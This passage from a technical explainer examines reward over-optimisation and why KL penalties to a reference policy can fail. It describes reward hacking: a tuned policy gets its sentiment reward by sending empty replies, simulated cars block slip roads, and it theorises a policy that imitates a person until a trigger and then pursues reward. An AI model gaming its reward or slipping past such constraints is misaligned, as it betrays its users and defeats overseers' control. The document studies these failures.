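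They also tested the KL penalty and found that, at any given divergence, the true score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. It made a large difference when Ackermann and colleagues had a language model judge maths answers.

A given divergence also doesn't imply the same risk under every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

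DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4's win rates for models trained with DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Adding a correction to the loss for answer length, a suspected cause, didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

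Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how these curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable true gain grows in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The K part is the limit derived above. The M part follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ · √(2 log N) above the mean on average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the KL divergence but raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

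The formula was tested on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. This fit is surprisingly good because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. The formula levels off at large K and never declines, so it can be used to estimate how much divergence the data can support, but not how much damage a larger divergence would do.

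### A likely answer can be a harmful one

Over-optimisation is a reason to stay near the reference only if the reference's own answers are good enough. The KL penalty doesn't measure whether they are, because it depends on how probable answers are and not on their content.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that together release a toxic gas. Half of the reference policy's answers are yes, 49.9% are vague, and 0.1% are clear warnings.

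| Policy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (harmful answer half the time) | 0 |
| Always the harmful answer | 0.69 |
| Always the clear warning | 6.91 |

The KL penalty for always giving the warning is ten times the penalty for always giving the harmful answer. A good reward model can overcome this difference. At β = 0.1, the warning becomes as likely as the harmful answer if its reward is 0.62 higher. But then the reward makes the policy safe, while the penalty still favors the harmful answer. If the reward model gives both answers the same reward, the harmful answer stays 500 times as likely as the warning, just as other tendencies of the reference survive tuning.

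The penalty can be strongest where the reference is least reliable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network fitted to expert movements, which predicts a normal distribution over actions for each situation. In situations the experts never encountered, this distribution narrowed almost to a point when it should have widened. If the policy and the reference have the same standard deviation s and their means differ by m, the KL divergence is m²/(2s²). A difference of 1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats at s = 1 and 50 nats at s = 0.1, so the penalty pulled the robots towards poor guesses. The robots learned much better with a reference that became less certain away from the demonstrations. The experiments involved continuous movements and don't establish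 that language models become overconfident in the same way.

### A trusted person and an imitation of that person

Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite danger, a reference that gives too much probability to too wide a range of outputs. They grant that the penalty would work well if the reference were a trusted person, such as someone who would never help with a crime. In practice the reference is a model trained to predict what people write, and a policy can stay close to that model without staying close to the person.

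Training the imitator minimises the KL divergence averaged over the person's actions, whereas the penalty averages over the tuned policy's actions. Suppose the imitator gives 1% probability to an action the person never takes, but otherwise matches the person. Averaged over the person's actions, the divergence between them is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has no penalty, but its divergence from the person, averaged over its own actions, is infinite. A policy that always takes the action the person never takes is 4.6 nats from the imitator.

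A good imitator has reason to keep some probability on such actions, since the person's behaviour in a new situation is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour, halving a program's initial weight for each additional bit of length. For any program that imitates the person, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some event first happens, then maximizes reward. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so data from before it can't favour either one. If the additional instructions take 100 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−100 of the shorter one's weight.

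Despite that small weight, a policy that follows the longer program incurs the KL penalty for switching only once. Its total KL divergence is at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, even if it then pursues the reward for the rest of its existence. Over 100,000 tokens, this averages at most 0.0007 nats per token.

More training data hardly raises the KL limit that would be safe. An event that has already occurred in the data can no longer trigger the switch, so the trigger must be an event that takes slightly more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

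No computer can run this ideal imitator, so the experiment tested for a similar effect in a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, wrote the student's part in a conversation, and a tuned policy wrote the teacher's. The policy earned a reward when a small classifier scored the student's replies as positive in sentiment. Its reference was also Mixtral. Instead of a KL penalty, the policy had a hard limit on its KL divergence from the reference of 10 or 20 nats over an entire 256-token transcript.

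The policy learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy used much of the allowed divergence on its first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more empty replies, so continuing added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 judged the untuned teacher better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy.

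Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data while staying within 10 nats of the reference model. Longer transcripts with the same total limit had a smaller divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence rather than the average per token.

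The experiment supports the theory's claim that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, and that reinforcement learning finds this behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether the policies with the highest rewards generally have short descriptions. The reward was crude, and there were only a few training runs.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence could be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, a policy may move 10% of its probability to something the trusted person would never do, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence rules this out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person, the only actions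 that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, which are the actions to worry about when the reward is wrong.

One proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person being imitated gives it. Suppose three plausible models give a risky action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a safe one 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The pessimistic imitator gives the risky action 0 and the safe one 0.8, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy's KL divergence from the person is never larger than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

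### Rewards with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that errors in the reward can also make a KL limit ineffective, even if the reference is entirely trustworthy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that under the reference this probability is either 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−t), which is not. If the policy is changed so that a share 10/t of its responses score above t, and it otherwise behaves the same, its average reward rises by at least about 10.

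| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL with a 1/t³ tail | KL with an e^(−t) tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, a policy can achieve the same gain in average reward at an ever smaller divergence by shifting a little probability to responses with more extreme scores. Shifting a larger share can make the gain arbitrarily large. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's responses are on average no better than the reference's. For such a reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite however large β is, and so is the soft value. The formula for the optimal policy therefore does not define a policy.

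Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens, and also tested the larger one on text from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but on this evidence catastrophic Goodhart isn't what goes wrong in ordinary RLHF.

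Over-optimisation therefore needs another explanation. If the reward model's error were independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of every measured gain would be real, and the true reward would never fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones, with an average error of zero at every level of quality. Although the distributions have light tails, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so stronger selection for high scores eventually favours mediocre answers.

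Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure but causes a different one if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

### Limiting the largest increase

KL averages the log-ratio, so a policy can make one kind of response much more likely than the reference does, as long as such responses stay rare. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the increase for every action. It ranks the reference's actions by reward, keeps the top ones that make up a fraction q of the reference's total probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action's probability can then grow by more than a factor of 1/q.

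At q = 0.01, an outcome that occurs once in a million times under the reference occurs at most once in 10,000 times under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats, but an ordinary KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow the same outcome up to 38% of the time. The quantilizer's guarantee is still relative to the reference, so it puts no useful limit on a harmful answer with a reference probability of 50%.

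Heavy-tailed errors also undermine the quantilizer's benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse selecting responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference's as the threshold rises. A very small q therefore gains nothing, although it doesn't make the average response worse.

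*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to the reference policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference's. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars behave like human drivers. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed faster while other cars waited indefinitely.

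Their main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 ].

If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and each gain over the reference is in standard deviations of that reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

If the proxy is the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C, and r = 0.5, then the optimal policy at β = 1 has a proxy gain of 0.84 and a χ² of 0.78, so its true gain is at least 0.15. A policy that always gives C has a proxy gain of 2.24 and a χ² of 9. The lower bound on its true gain is −0.72, so this policy could be worse than the reference.

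This theorem suggests replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ². When the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference does, the log-ratio is 2.3 and the bracketed term in χ² is 9. At 22,000 times as likely, they are 10 and about 22,000, so a χ² penalty penalizes extreme departures much more heavily than KL does. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in RLHF, each at its best strength, again using a larger reward model as the true reward.

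| Training | True reward in RLHF |
|---|---|
| Reference | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the evidence for χ² in RLHF is weak.

Changing what the penalty compares had a larger effect. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise divergence in how often the agent reaches each state, rather than in its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses at every step kept the agent's actions close to the reference's but led to dangerous blood sugar levels. The best policies with a penalty on actions scored about −73,000 to −75,000, no better than the reference's −72,600. Penalising divergence in states and actions together improved the score to −47,600. The two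 comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for a language model that uses tools.

The penalty strength in the theorem depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. The definition of reward hacking also sets a low standard. It uses the reference policy as the zero point, as the inaction baseline does with inaction for side effects, so a policy that gives harmful answers as often as the reference does doesn't count as reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

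### Clipped log-ratios and flat rewards

Developers often clip the log-ratios, which weakens the penalty. A few sampled responses can have enormous log-ratios that make training unstable, so the code replaces any log-ratio outside the range from −τ to τ with the nearest limit. With τ = 10, a response with a log-ratio of 50 incurs the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10. Clipping removes the guarantee that responses impossible under the reference stay impossible, because their penalty is now at most β · τ.

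Tang and colleagues show that clipping changes the objective by at most β times the average amount cut off, and that more samples don't remove this bias. They recommend a threshold that balances the bias against sampling noise. At 95% confidence with one response per prompt, their rule clips about 6% of the log-ratios for 10,000 prompts and about 0.6% for a million. They report no experiments with the rule. Its aim is to minimise error in estimating the objective, not to prevent rare disasters, and it clips the responses that have moved furthest from the reference.

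Ackermann and colleagues replace closeness to the reference with a gradient penalty that steers training away from sharp peaks in the learned reward, whether or not the reference would have written the answers found there. A policy can then adopt a good answer that the reference rarely gives, provided that similar answers also score well.

Ackermann and colleagues' argument covers only errors that produce sharp peaks in the reward. A reward model that consistently overrates flattery gives high scores to a wide range of flattering answers, and small changes in wording hardly affect those scores. They acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their method avoids such flat but incorrect regions.
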